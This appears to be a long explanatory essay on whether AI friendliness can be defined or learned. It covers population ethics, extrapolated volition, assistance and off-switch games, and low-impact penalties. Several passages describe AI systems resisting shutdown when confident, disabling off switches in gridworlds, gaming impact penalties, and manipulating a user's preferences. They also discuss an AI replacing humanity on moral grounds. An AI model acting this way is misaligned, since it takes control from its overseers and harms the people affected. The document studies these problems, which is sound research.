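These are good reasons to reject some methods, but several defensible ones remain, and the question of who gets a vote is still open. Conitzer and colleagues would ideally consider everyone the system affects, with representatives for small children and animals. In practice, developers have mostly recruited raters through online work platforms. A powerful AI might also affect more future people than living ones, and nobody can poll people who have not been born.

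### People who do not exist yet

Suppose an AI makes everyone alive richer by exhausting the soil. The people of 2200 are poor, but their lives are still worth living. A more careful AI would have preserved the soil, but it would also have changed who met whom and when they had children, so different people would have been alive in 2200. The poor people of 2200 are therefore no worse off, because they would otherwise never have existed, and exhausting the soil counts as an improvement even under the Pareto rule.

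This is the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit discussed in 1984. It is a serious objection to any definition of friendliness that counts only harms to particular people. The natural solution is to compare how well people live in 2200, whoever they are. But an AI may also change how many people there are, and comparing populations of different sizes is difficult even if we know exactly how well everyone's life goes.

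Eckersley presents several theorems of this kind by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. The simplest shows that four attractive judgements contradict each other. Take a billion people with excellent lives, at a welfare of 100, and make these changes:

1. Raise them all to 101 and add 100 billion people at 1, whose lives are barely worth living. This shouldn't make things worse, since everyone already there gains and the new people have lives worth living.
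2. Put all 101 billion people at 2. If the added group is large enough, this should be at least as good, because it ends a vast inequality and helps most people.
3. Raise everyone to 3. This is better.

So 101 billion people at 3 are better than a billion at 100. But most people also judge that some population with excellent lives is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living. If the original billion are such a population, they are at least as good as the 101 billion, which contradicts the first conclusion.

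A utility function ranks outcomes by number, and such a ranking cannot be circular, so any utility function that covers these outcomes must violate at least one of the four judgements. Eckersley points out that learning the function from people's feedback does not avoid this problem if the result is still a single ranking of all outcomes.

Eckersley's solution is to make the AI's objective uncertain, so that it gives a probability that one outcome is better than another instead of ranking them. It cannot be fully confident in all four judgements, because every consistent ranking violates at least one of them. The probabilities of violating them must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one must be 1/4 or more, or 1/n or more for a circle of n judgements. Alternatively, the AI could leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. He proves that it would have to leave at least two pairs in the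 circle unranked, because accepting the judgements on all but one pair would determine the ranking of the last.

Such an AI could take the action most likely to be best if that action led by a wide enough margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. Eckersley also conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents that are certain of an open-ended objective will nearly always try to disempower others, while uncertain agents will do so only if others threaten a wide range of objectives.

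The proposal depends on how the AI handles its uncertainty. If it averaged the scores that rival moral theories give to each outcome, the average would be another utility function, and the theorem would apply again. The AI could avoid this by asking for supervision, but its supervisors may hold all four contradictory judgements. Still, refusing to rank some outcomes is better than having an AI act on a ranking its makers chose arbitrarily.

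### How far ahead to count

Suppose an AI's irrigation plan produces 3 units of benefit a year for 20 years, then 1 unit of harm a year for the next century because it has drained the groundwater. After 20 years the total is +60, after 80 it is zero, and after 120 it is −40. Economists often give less weight to later effects. If each year counts 3% less than the one before, the total over all 120 years is about +27. The choice of time limit or discount rate can therefore determine whether the plan counts as good for people.

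Counting all effects forever would avoid choosing a time limit, but in 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that nobody has any idea what the long-run effects of an action will be. He concluded that we cannot use consequences to decide what to do. In *Cluelessness*, Hilary Greaves (2016) accepts part of this. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds. That delay changes which children they conceive, and therefore everything those children go on to do.

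These effects don't fade over time, because the number of people whose existence depends on the act grows with each generation. They are also unlikely to cancel out. If 10,000 independent effects are each equally likely to be +1 or −1, their sum will typically be about 80 away from zero, and for a million effects it will be about 800. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that one act will have better results than another over all time. If so, nobody could confidently call an AI friendly on the basis of its total results.

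Expected value may still give an answer. For any story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does, so the two possibilities cancel. Lenman objected that this relies on the principle that possibilities are equally probable when no evidence favours any of them, and that this principle can contradict itself. If we know nothing about a book's colour, the probability that it is red is one half if we divide the possibilities into red and not red, but one fifth if we list five possible colours. Greaves replied that this refutes only an unrestricted version of the principle, and that some version is needed even to interpret medical trials.

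Others have criticised Lenman for different reasons. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, holds that Lenman's argument should trouble people who judge by consequences no more than general scepticism about knowledge troubles people who believe in a real world. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay with the same title as Lenman's, argues that the question of what matters is separate from whether we can reliably track it.

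Greaves considers some cases much harder than the old lady's. Insecticide-treated bednets save children from malaria, but they also affect the size of the population. There are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. These arguments are not symmetrical, so they do not simply cancel, and it is unclear how to weigh them. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* denies that simple and complex cases differ in this way and argues that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes.

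A powerful AI seems more like the bednets case than the old lady case, because it could systematically change birth rates, politics and wealth. Greaves explores the idea that in such cases people should use a range of probabilities instead of one precise estimate. If building the AI looked better than not building it on some of those probabilities and worse on others, its expected effect would be neither clearly positive nor clearly negative. An examiner could still reach a verdict on its effects over the next thirty years, but would have to state that the verdict covers only that period.

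### When the AI changes what people want

An AI may also change the preferences by which people judge it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Bob does not want to see them, but after one showing he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. His original preferences score each showing at −100, and his new ones score it at +100. If the AI does this three times, the total is −300 by his original preferences and +300 by his new ones.

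| Preferences used | Score |
|---|---|
| Bob's original preferences | −300 |
| Bob's preferences at the time of each showing | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 |
| Bob's final preferences | +300 |

If an AI is judged by the preferences people have after it has influenced them, it is free to manipulate them. Judging it by the preferences they had beforehand can trap people in their mistakes. For example, if a man still approves of his unhealthy patterns of thought when he begins therapy with a chatbot, the chatbot will encourage them. Extrapolated volition would use what people would want on reflection, but somebody has to find out what that is.

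Carroll and colleagues compared eight such objectives and found that each either encouraged undesirable influence or made the AI too cautious. One of their own proposals lets the AI act only if the person would not rate the result below inaction under any preferences they could come to have. This resembles the Pareto rule, with a person's possible selves in place of different people, and it has the same drawback, since the AI may do nothing in Bob's case.

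From the scores alone, we cannot tell Bob's case apart from that of the student whose tutor led her to love mathematics. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same scores can make the influence seem desirable. A verdict based only on preferences therefore leaves out whether the AI informed or deceived someone, which most people care about.

### Disagreements that block a verdict

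If an AI killed everyone against their will, the outcome would count as bad under all four rules from the village and under any voting method that respects unanimous preferences. The non-identity problem would not excuse the killing, because the victims are particular people who already exist. There are two exceptions. If the AI first persuaded everyone to welcome death, someone who judges by final preferences would have to approve, which is a good reason not to rely on final preferences alone. Extinction could also count as better under the total rule if future lives would contain more bad than good.

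An AI that made roads safer without making anyone worse off would satisfy every rule for whose good counts and how to combine gains and losses, over any period in which its effects were foreseeable. Disputes about these rules prevent a verdict on whether an AI is friendly when it imposes a heavy loss on a few people to give many people small gains, changes how many people will ever live, or creates the preferences that lead people to approve of it.

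People who agree that extinction is bad can still disagree about how much risk of it is acceptable. Suppose an AI would save 50 million lives but has a one in 1,000 chance of killing all eight billion people alive. If only living people count, the expected loss is 8 million lives, so the AI is acceptable under the total rule. If extinction would also prevent a trillion future people from living, and each of their lives counts equally, the expected loss is more than a billion lives, and the AI is unacceptable under the same rule.

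## Can an AI be left to find out what is good for people?

If nobody can write down what is good for people, designers might build a machine that finds out. The machine, rather than its designers, would work out how to measure welfare and how to add up gains and losses, using a source that already contains the answer. Researchers have proposed human minds, human behaviour and moral truth as sources. The worry about each is that designers still have to tell the machine how to interpret it, and the result might depend more on their instructions than on the source.

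### Treating goals as guesses

In his 2001 book, Yudkowsky looked for a way to build a machine that would not resist correction, unlike the car-factory AI, which resists when its managers try to change its goal.

His remedy was to make the AI uncertain about its goals. It would treat its description of friendliness as a guess about something outside itself, which could be wrong just as an astronomer's description of a planet can be. The AI would then have a reason to welcome corrections. He compared this with two simpler designs that lack such a reason. An AI that aims at whatever it has stored under the label "friendliness" could succeed by replacing it with an easier goal. An AI that aims at the description itself has no reason to make that replacement, but it would resist its programmers' attempts to improve the description.

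If a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the AI's description of friendliness, and the description has a 90% chance of being right, the plan has an 81% chance of being friendly. In most decisions, doubt about the description affects every option equally, so it doesn't change which one is best. But an AI that cut itself off from its programmers would lose its chance to find out whether the description is wrong. It therefore has a reason to keep listening to them even if nobody has ordered it to.

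The AI treats what the programmers tell it as evidence. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI starts out 90% sure that some action is friendly. It expects the programmers to approve of 80% of friendly actions and to object to 90% of unfriendly ones, and it thinks they rarely make mistakes. If they approve, its confidence rises to 99.86%. If they object, it falls to 0.1%. If they say nothing, it rises to 95.24%, because the AI expects them to comment more often on unfriendly actions than on friendly ones.

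This works only if the programmers know what friendliness is, and the AI believes they do because they told it so. Yudkowsky admitted that this was circular but thought it harmless as long as the programmers were in fact reliable. He also warned that attaching probabilities to goals is not enough, because without a very careful definition, the system's real goal will become whatever signal changes the probabilities. If that signal is an approving message, the AI has a reason to make the message arrive.

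### The "actual definition" of 2001

In a part of the book headed "The Actual Definition of Friendliness", Yudkowsky divided each person into three layers. The "panhuman" layer contains the complex traits that almost everyone shares. The "Gaussian" layer contains traits that vary in degree, such as the strength of an emotion, and usually follow a bell curve. The personality layer contains each person's own beliefs and ideas. The AI would base its values on the first two layers and ignore the programmers' personalities, so that any competent team would end up with the same AI.

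It would then superimpose the shared layers of everyone on Earth. Selfish wishes would mostly cancel out because each favours a different person, while altruistic wishes would reinforce each other. In one example, a boy wants all of a candy bar and a girl wants to split it evenly. Giving the boy three-quarters would be a compromise, but not fair. Yudkowsky argued that if 95% of humanity agrees that half each is fair, and the other 5% each think it fairer to have the whole solar system for themselves, the 5% do not change the result.

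He did not require people to agree about everything. The definition had to be clear enough to rule out exterminating humanity to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. It also had to be at least as good as anything a living human would come up with. Any remaining disagreements had to matter very little to each person compared with what everyone gained.

A scan of human minds would not supply all of this. Nearly all parents favour their own children, so that preference belongs to the shared layer. But each parent favours different children, and the preferences would cancel out. Many people consider this partiality a virtue, not a bias that a machine should average away. Yudkowsky himself also chose to settle the most basic questions of fairness by majority vote, rather than deriving that rule from human minds.

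In May 2003, Hibbard objected that only a finished superintelligence could apply this definition, because an AI would have to know most of humanity very well to separate the layers. Until then, it would need other values to guide its learning, and the book left the programmers to choose them. Hibbard expected wealthy companies and governments to employ the programmers and to choose values that served profit or power. He wanted government regulation to prevent this.

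Yudkowsky agreed that the theory would be unfinished until someone could specify how to teach the AI. He thought a young friendly AI should not act in the real world at all. If it had to, it might as well do what its programmer said, though perhaps it could veto instructions, because the programmer would understand the world better. He was not worried about companies choosing selfish values. He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI any set of values could give it representative ones, and that someone who tried without knowing how was more likely to destroy the world than to rule it.

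His answer about the young AI is sensible, but it makes the definition much less useful. As long as people could still test and repair the machine, it would be following its programmers, and nobody could compare its behaviour with the definition. His answer about companies assumes that those who can build in representative values will want to, but a company might know how to do that and still prefer to build in its own values.

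### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) replaced the three layers with a procedure. The AI would work out what people would want under better conditions and act where those wishes agreed. He explained some of the steps with an example about a man called Fred.

1. People know more. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. If he knew this he would ask for box B, so that is what the AI takes him to want.
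2. They think faster. Someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week's thought he would see a simpler way and prefer it.
3. They are more the people they wish they were. Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real reason is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. With less hatred he would be horrified at the idea, so the AI leaves it out.
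4. They have grown up further together. The AI predicts how people would influence each other, because nobody forms values alone in a padded cell.
5. The AI looks for agreement. This isn't a simple majority vote, since a strong and settled wish of 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused wish of 60%.
6. The AI applies the procedure to itself. If people would not want some of their desires to count, it ignores them, and if they would want a different procedure, it switches to that one.

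Yudkowsky expected some of these predictions to be poor. They might have a large "spread", meaning many different answers were likely. A person's wishes might be in a "muddle", like those of someone who wants a banana only when he doesn't have one. Or the "distance" between the answer and what people now think might be so great that nobody could explain it to them.

In all three cases the AI should be slower to act, and it should need more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. If there were an 80% chance that our remote future selves would place huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand, the AI might be justified in stopping people from destroying the cheesecakes they have, but not in filling their lives with cheesecake. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to predict, a young AI should call a programmer or shut down.

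Yudkowsky wanted to extrapolate people's values rather than just record them, because values improve. He was chilled by how recently Black Americans had to ride in the back of the bus, and he expected future people to be just as shocked by some ordinary practices of today. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) makes the same point about the ancient Greeks. If they had built superhuman machines and made their own values the machines' final goal, we would consider the result a tragedy. The paper therefore suggests giving machines "an algorithm for figuring out what our values would be" if we were wiser and better informed. In another paper, Muehlhauser recommended theories of this kind after arguing that human values are complex and hard to specify.

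The procedure removes many choices from the programmers. Yudkowsky pointed out that people have hundreds of psychological drives, so a machine given ten commandments would disregard everything they left out. His AI would study the whole mind instead. However, he conceded that programmers must still choose its starting procedure, and that different starting procedures might lead to different final ones, each acceptable by its own standards.

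The village water supply shows how this could happen. Suppose changing it would leave nine villagers 3 units better off each and the tenth 40 worse off. An AI that counts heads makes the change, and if the villagers vote on whether it should keep counting heads, the nine outvote the tenth. An AI that weighs wishes by how much is at stake leaves the supply alone, and if the villagers' wishes about that method are weighed the same way, the tenth villager's 40 outweighs the other nine's 27. The villagers therefore appear to choose whichever method the AI already uses. Reflection might bring them to agree, but nobody knows that it would.

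Within two days of writing the essay, Yudkowsky decided that his rules about agreement could make it too hard for people to replace the starting procedure with a better one, so he no longer wanted to rely on those rules at the start.

The programmers must also choose whose minds to study. Yudkowsky's later summary, a wiki entry titled *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* and last updated in 2023, specifies people who currently exist. Bostrom has asked whether this group should include embryos and people with severe dementia, and whether a procedure based only on humans would be ungenerous to animals and digital minds. The summary recommends the idea only to those who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with complicated targets. Coherent extrapolated volition therefore proposes a goal for an AI but leaves open how to make the AI pursue it.

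### Can a program work out what people would have valued?

In *Why friendly AIs won't be that friendly*, Boyles and Joaquin (2020) reply to Muehlhauser and Bostrom that such machines would disappoint us. They argue that programmers would have to specify infinitely many conditions under which to imagine people, that it is hard to say which values are better than our present ones, and that the imagined conditions have no clear connection to better values.

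The objection about infinitely many conditions is weak if the machine can generalise, though one could still object that it might predict badly. A weather program doesn't need a separate instruction for every arrangement of clouds. Likewise, an AI with a good model of Fred could predict what he would do if he knew where the diamond was, even if no programmer had described that situation.

Nobody can list the better values. This is also not an objection in principle, since the algorithm is supposed to find them, but it makes the algorithm hard to test. A programmer can check that it gives Fred the right box. But if it classifies sending children to school as a terrible crime, which is one of Yudkowsky's examples of what future people might think, the programmer can't tell whether this is a moral discovery or a bug.

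The most serious problem is that knowing more and thinking faster need not make a person kinder. A torturer who learned more about anatomy and thought faster might just become better at torture. Yudkowsky's third condition is supposed to prevent this, because most people wish to be kinder than they are. But some people wish they were more ruthless, and for them the condition makes the result worse. Whether the process improves humanity's values as a whole depends on facts about people that nobody has established. Yudkowsky wrote that he wasn't sure extrapolation would bring out the good in human nature.

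These objections apply to one way of making advanced AI friendly, so they don't show that it will be unfriendly. Even with that approach, a flawed extrapolation might be better than the values the AI's programmers would have written down.

### Learning from what people do

Russell's 2019 book proposes a method that doesn't require a complete model of anyone's mind. He gives three principles for developers, which he does not mean them to write into the machine as code:

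1. The machine has a single goal, which is to satisfy people's preferences as fully as possible.
2. It starts out unsure what people prefer.
3. Whatever it learns about their preferences comes, in the end, from how people behave.

He counts any choice between options as behaviour, which would include what people say as well as what they buy.

Researchers turn these principles into mathematics with an assistance game. A human and a machine act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the human knows what the reward depends on. Let θ stand for the human's preferences. The machine starts with a probability for each possible θ and revises it when it sees the human do something:

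P(θ | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | θ) × P(θ)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". A preference becomes more probable if it would have made the observed behaviour likely. The human and the machine share a reward, so the machine does best by learning what the human wants, and the human has a reason to teach it.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) applies this idea to a machine that a person might want to turn off. The machine can act at once and prevent the person from stopping it, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the machine off.

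Suppose the wheat planner is considering draining a marsh. It thinks there is an 80% chance that people would value the result at +10 and a 20% chance that they would value it at −20, perhaps because the marsh protects a town from floods. Switching itself off is worth 0. Draining the marsh at once has an expected value of

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = +4.

If the planner waits and the person knows whether the plan is good, the plan goes ahead only if it is good. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = +8. The planner does better by leaving the switch alone, even though its only goal is the plan's value and it has no instruction to obey.

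If the person is perfectly informed and rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, because the person picks the better outcome in every case. But if the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 8 − 12e. When e exceeds one third, this is less than +4, and the planner would drain the marsh without asking.

| Planner's confidence that the plan is good | Act at once | Wait, if the person never errs | Wait, if the person errs 10% of the time |
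|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 6.8 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

*The Off-Switch Game* assumes that the person is somewhat rational and that the machine is uncertain about what the person wants. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the original paper's specific assumptions about the machine's beliefs and people's mistakes, calling them unrealistic. It works out what the machine does for any pattern of beliefs and mistakes, and finds that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics.

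In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person first sends the machine a message about their preferences, and the machine uses it to estimate how much they value each option. If the person is fully rational, the machine never disables its switch. If the person's rationality is limited, the machine leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. The paper concludes that developers should not build AI systems on machine-learning models that don't account for uncertainty. But uncertainty isn't enough on its own, because a planner that is only 80% sure will still act at once if it estimates that the person errs 40% of the time.

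### When the machine misreads behaviour

To learn people's preferences from their behaviour, a machine must assume something about how preferences produce behaviour. The term P(behaviour | θ) in the formula expresses this assumption. If the designers get it wrong, more evidence can make the machine more wrong about what people prefer.

Suppose a man buys cigarettes every day but would rather quit. His AI assistant starts out thinking it equally likely that he wants to smoke and that he wants to quit. It assumes that people act on their preferences 90% of the time, so a man who wanted to smoke would buy cigarettes on 90% of days and a man who wanted to quit would buy them on only 10%. Each purchase multiplies the odds that he wants to smoke by nine, so after five days they are 59,049 to 1. If the man then asks the assistant to stop ordering cigarettes, and it treats the request as one more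 piece of evidence with the same 90% reliability, the odds only fall to 6,561 to 1 and it concludes that he misspoke.

Addicted people who want to quit might buy cigarettes just as often as contented smokers. If so, the purchases would not be evidence of which kind of person he was, and the odds should have stayed even.

Designers could give the assistant a better model of addiction and tell it to trust considered statements more than purchases. That would help this man, but the designers would have decided which of his choices express his real preferences. The same rule could mislead the assistant about another man, who might say he wants to quit only because his doctor is listening.

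An AI can't work out both people's preferences and their mistakes from behaviour alone, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of the two. A chess beginner who loses every game might be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and succeeding. People find the second explanation absurd because they already know that beginners usually want to win. The AI needs to get that assumption from another source, because watching more games won't provide it.

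Russell's first principle also defines a good effect as one that satisfies people's preferences. It therefore has the same problem with machines that change what people want. When many people are involved, it also needs a rule for combining their preferences, and Arrow's theorem makes that rule hard to choose if the machine learns only rankings. Designers whose machine learns from behaviour don't have to list what people care about, but they still have to make these decisions.

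### When the machine has no more questions

A machine that defers because it is uncertain has less reason to defer as it learns, which critics call the problem of fully updated deference. At 80% confidence, the wheat planner defers to a person who is wrong up to a third of the time. At 99%, it defers only if the person is wrong less than about 2% of the time, and at 99.99% the limit is about one time in 5,000. Few people judge marshes that reliably, so a planner this confident would rarely defer. The 2001 design has the same problem, because it listens to its programmers out of doubt about what friendliness is.

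A defender can reply that this is how things should be. If the planner knows what people want, switching it off by mistake makes everyone worse off. The planner also need not keep asking for permission, just as a good doctor does not ask a patient again before every stitch.

The reply works if the planner's confidence is justified. The cigarette-buying assistant was also confident, and it was wrong because of an assumption its designers made. People want an off switch mainly for machines that are mistaken without knowing it, and by its own calculations such a machine has no reason to let anyone use the switch.

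Russell requires the machine to give every logically possible preference some probability, which may be very small, so it can never become completely certain. This doesn't keep the machine deferring, because the planner stops waiting well before it is 100% certain. It also doesn't help the smoker, whose true preference always had some probability, but too little to matter.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* models a single exchange and leaves repeated ones to later work. This problem would appear in repeated exchanges, since each round gives the machine another chance to become certain of people's preferences. Designers could have a machine accept shutdown regardless of what it believes about those preferences, but its obedience would then no longer come from what it had learned about them.

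### Would a rational machine discover how to act?

Some philosophers think a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out how it ought to act without a scan of people's minds or a record of their behaviour. Kornai, for example, claims that the logic of such machines would compel them to behave morally. In 2022, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued that since people can ask whether their goals are sensible, a superintelligence should be able to do so too. An AI built to make paperclips might then realise that making them forever isn't worthwhile.

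In 2020, the philosopher Peter Railton pointed to evidence that psychopaths' moral failings go together with particular failures of thinking. He suggested that learning moral values and learning to respond properly to the rest of the world depend on each other. Petersen, in *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), takes the prospect of human extinction very seriously but is more hopeful than Bostrom. He thinks a machine with complex goals would have to reason about them, and that this reasoning might be ethical because no sharp line separates one agent's goals from another's.

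Muehlhauser and Bostrom answer with the orthogonality thesis. They think people mistakenly link intelligence to morality because they imagine machines to be like themselves. They add that the link doesn't hold even for people, since some very intelligent people are immoral.

Much of this dispute concerns moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right has some motive to do it. If internalism is false, a machine could know every moral truth and ignore them all, just as the car-factory AI can know that its managers want red cars without acting on it. Yudkowsky challenged the economist Caplan (2016) to say which steps he denied in the case for worrying about unfriendly AI. One step was that AIs are not automatically nice and that moral internalism is false. Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice but said the rest had too much jargon for him to be sure.

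Even if internalism is true, it may not help much. A person can sincerely judge that giving to charity is right, feel some inclination to do it, and still spend the money on a boat. For the machine to be safe, its moral motive would have to be stronger than its other motives. Railton's evidence is also less reassuring than it looks, because a psychopath with some mental deficits can still be clever enough to do great harm. The evidence does suggest that training might tend to produce intelligence and moral sensitivity together, and the mere possibility of an intelligent, immoral machine doesn't disprove this. But humans grow up among people they depend on, so a tendency found in them is weak grounds for trusting a machine that didn't grow up that way.

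Yudkowsky once held a similar hope. At 16, because of what he later called a huge philosophical blunder, he thought he could create a friendly AI just by building a powerful self-improving system and sending it on its way. He didn't admit there was a problem until he was 20. By 2001 he treated objective morality as only one possibility. By this he meant moral claims that are provable facts and don't depend on any moral claim someone already accepts. He wrote that people want a meaning of life "that can be explained to a rock". He doubted they would get one, and he wanted an AI that could cope whether or not it existed.

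Designers could supply the missing motive by making it the machine's objective to find out what is morally right and do it. But what is right might not be good for humanity. If the correct moral theory requires maximising total happiness, and a machine could fill the Earth with beings much happier than people, then it might have a duty to replace us. A machine that did so would be acting morally, but it would still be unfriendly by the definition this inquiry started from.

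Some thinkers have been fairly relaxed about such an outcome. The roboticist Hans Moravec suggested that people could think of the robots that displace them as their "mind children", and the economist Robin Hanson has asked whether it is selfish to insist that human values dominate forever. Muehlhauser and Bostrom reply that not everyone would welcome a future in which children kill their parents. They add that even people willing to sacrifice themselves for a greater good would have to work hard to ensure that something good replaced them, rather than a solar system full of computers working on the Riemann hypothesis.

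The computer scientist Eray Özkural also questioned human-centred goals. In 2014 he considered giving machines universal goals instead, such as preserving and spreading life and culture or maximising the number of free minds. He acknowledged that such goals can look benevolent and still carry serious risks. A machine that maximised the number of free minds, for example, might compete with people for space and energy. Özkural's objection concerns which goals machines should have, so accepting it means no longer defining friendliness by the effect on humanity.

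Bostrom has discussed a mixed design in which the AI follows humanity's extrapolated volition unless that would be morally impermissible. This gives people's wishes more weight, but the AI still needs a way to tell what is impermissible, and the obvious starting point is human moral judgement. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, evolution shaped that judgement to help our ancestors reproduce, and would have done so whether or not the resulting beliefs were true. If moral truth is independent of what people think, a machine that started from human intuitions might therefore start from false moral beliefs.

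Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, consider what evolutionary debunking arguments mean for AI and favour a parliamentary approach. In a moral parliament, delegates for rival moral theories bargain and vote, usually with more seats for the more credible theories. This makes it less likely that one mistaken theory will control everything the machine does. However, somebody still has to decide how many seats each theory gets, and theories that nobody has thought of are not represented.

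## Can an AI without human values be made to benefit people?

Finding out what people value is hard for a machine, so some researchers have proposed objectives that don't mention human good but might still benefit people. A machine could change the world as little as possible, give people more options, accept correction from its overseers, or have no goals and only answer questions. Each design still requires somebody to judge what is good for people, but they often have to specify much less than a full account of human values.

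### Penalising change

An AI with the job of filtering spam could succeed by shutting down the internet. Its designers could forbid that, but a more powerful AI would have more ways to do damage, and the list of prohibitions would have to grow with it. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, suggested penalising every large change instead:

U = u − μR

Here u is the AI's score on the task, R is its impact, and μ is the weight given to impact. The score u has an upper limit but R does not, so no amount of filtered spam could make up for a very large impact.

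Their baseline is a world in which the AI was never turned on. The AI can estimate what that world would be like only if there was some chance of it happening, so they imagine sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas that very occasionally blocks it. Let X mean that the signal gets through. The AI then compares its forecast of the future given X with its forecast given not-X.

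Any machine moves some atoms, so the comparison has to ignore trivial differences. Armstrong and Levinstein would describe the world by millions or even billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One possible penalty is

R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | not X)|

where V is a complete set of these readings, and the formula picks out the set whose probability changes most. An AI that took over the world could hardly avoid disturbing some of the readings. It would pay a penalty even though nobody had told it what power is or why people would object to its taking it.

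Only changes the AI can predict count toward its effect on humanity. Suppose the AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who eats apricots instead of biscuits and therefore votes for the candidate who wins by one vote. The result matters a great deal, but the AI could not have foreseen it, so its forecasts with and without the breakfast are nearly the same.

This formula can give a tiny penalty to an AI that changes everything. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely futures without the AI and a completely different 1,000 equally likely futures with it. No future's probability changes by more than 0.001, so the penalty is tiny. Adding up the differences would fix this, because the sum would be 2, the highest it can be. Armstrong and Levinstein offer the formula only as one that could work, and they mention several others. One of these measures impact by how much evidence an investigator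 would need, perhaps 50 years later, to tell whether the AI had ever been on. By this measure, a 19th-century Londoner who left no trace probably had very little impact.

Another version requires that switching on the AI make little expected difference to any utility function in a large set. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that this set should roughly cover everything people may care about, and that an AI could help to choose it. This version does depend on human values, but they are easier to specify here because the set can include many values that nobody holds, and designers don't have to say which values are right or how to weigh them against each other.

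### Low impact in simulated worlds

Later researchers built penalties that they could compute in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the AI's reward at each step:

total reward = r − β × d(s; s′)

In this formula, r is the reward for the task, s is the state of the world, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far s is from s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty. A robot that makes omelettes has to break eggs, and the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty. A robot that could walk round a vase gains very little by breaking it, so the penalty is greater than the gain.

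They tested three baselines for penalties on how much a robot changes the world. One is the state of the world at the start. In a simulated restaurant, a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry customer while a robot crosses the room. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so some of the penalties led the robot to take the sushi off the belt. Another baseline is what would have happened if the robot had never acted. In another simulation, the robot gets 50 points for rescuing a vase from a belt. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline, and some robots collected the points and then put the vase back on the belt.

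The third baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that step. This removed both problems, but on its own it misses delayed effects, because a robot that puts a vase on a conveyor belt has not yet broken it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore also compare what would happen later in each case if the robot took no further action.

The measure of distance matters too. A simple measure asks only how hard it would be to return to the baseline, so it gives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Relative reachability measures how many states the AI has put out of reach:

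d(s; s′) = (1/N) × Σ max{0, R(s′; x) − R(s; x)}

Here N is the number of possible states, the sum runs over every state x, and R(s; x) measures how easily the AI could get from s to x, on a scale from 0 (it cannot) to 1 (it certainly can).

Suppose a room contains three vases, each either whole or permanently broken. While every vase is whole, the AI can reach all eight possible states. Breaking one vase puts four of them out of reach, so the penalty is 4/8, or 0.5. The penalty is 0.75 for breaking two vases and 0.875 for breaking all three. It grows with the damage, but the third vase adds only a quarter as much as the first. The penalties would be the same if one of the vases were a person, who is either alive or dead.

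Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a related penalty called attainable utility preservation. It measures how much an action changes the AI's ability to pursue other goals:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing)

R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for taking action a in state s. Each Qᵢ is the score the AI could expect on some other goal if it pursued that goal as well as possible after either taking the action or doing nothing. Suppose there are three other goals, and after doing nothing the AI could score 10, 10 and 20 on them, which add up to 40. If an action changes these scores to 6, 10 and 24, the sizes of the changes add up to 8, a fifth of 40. With λ at 0.67, Turner and colleagues' default, the action reduces the AI's reward by about 0.13.

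They chose the other goals at random, and five were enough to prevent side effects. None of the five needed to resemble "don't break things". Their explanation is that an agent able to achieve one goal tends to be able to achieve others. A factory robot that wrecks an expensive machine makes it harder to produce any kind of widget, including whichever kind the owners turn out to want.

| Test | Side effect to avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
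|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | wedging a crate in a corner | fails | passes | passes |
| Damage | bumping into a person | fails | passes | passes |
| Correction | disabling the off switch | fails | fails | passes |
| Offset | rescuing a vase and then putting it back | passes | fails | passes |
| Interference | stopping a pallet on its way to a person | passes | passes | passes |

The relative reachability agent in these tests used the baseline in which the AI never acts. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests with their design choices. Their own agent had a perfect model of its world, and a version that learned without a model disabled the off switch.

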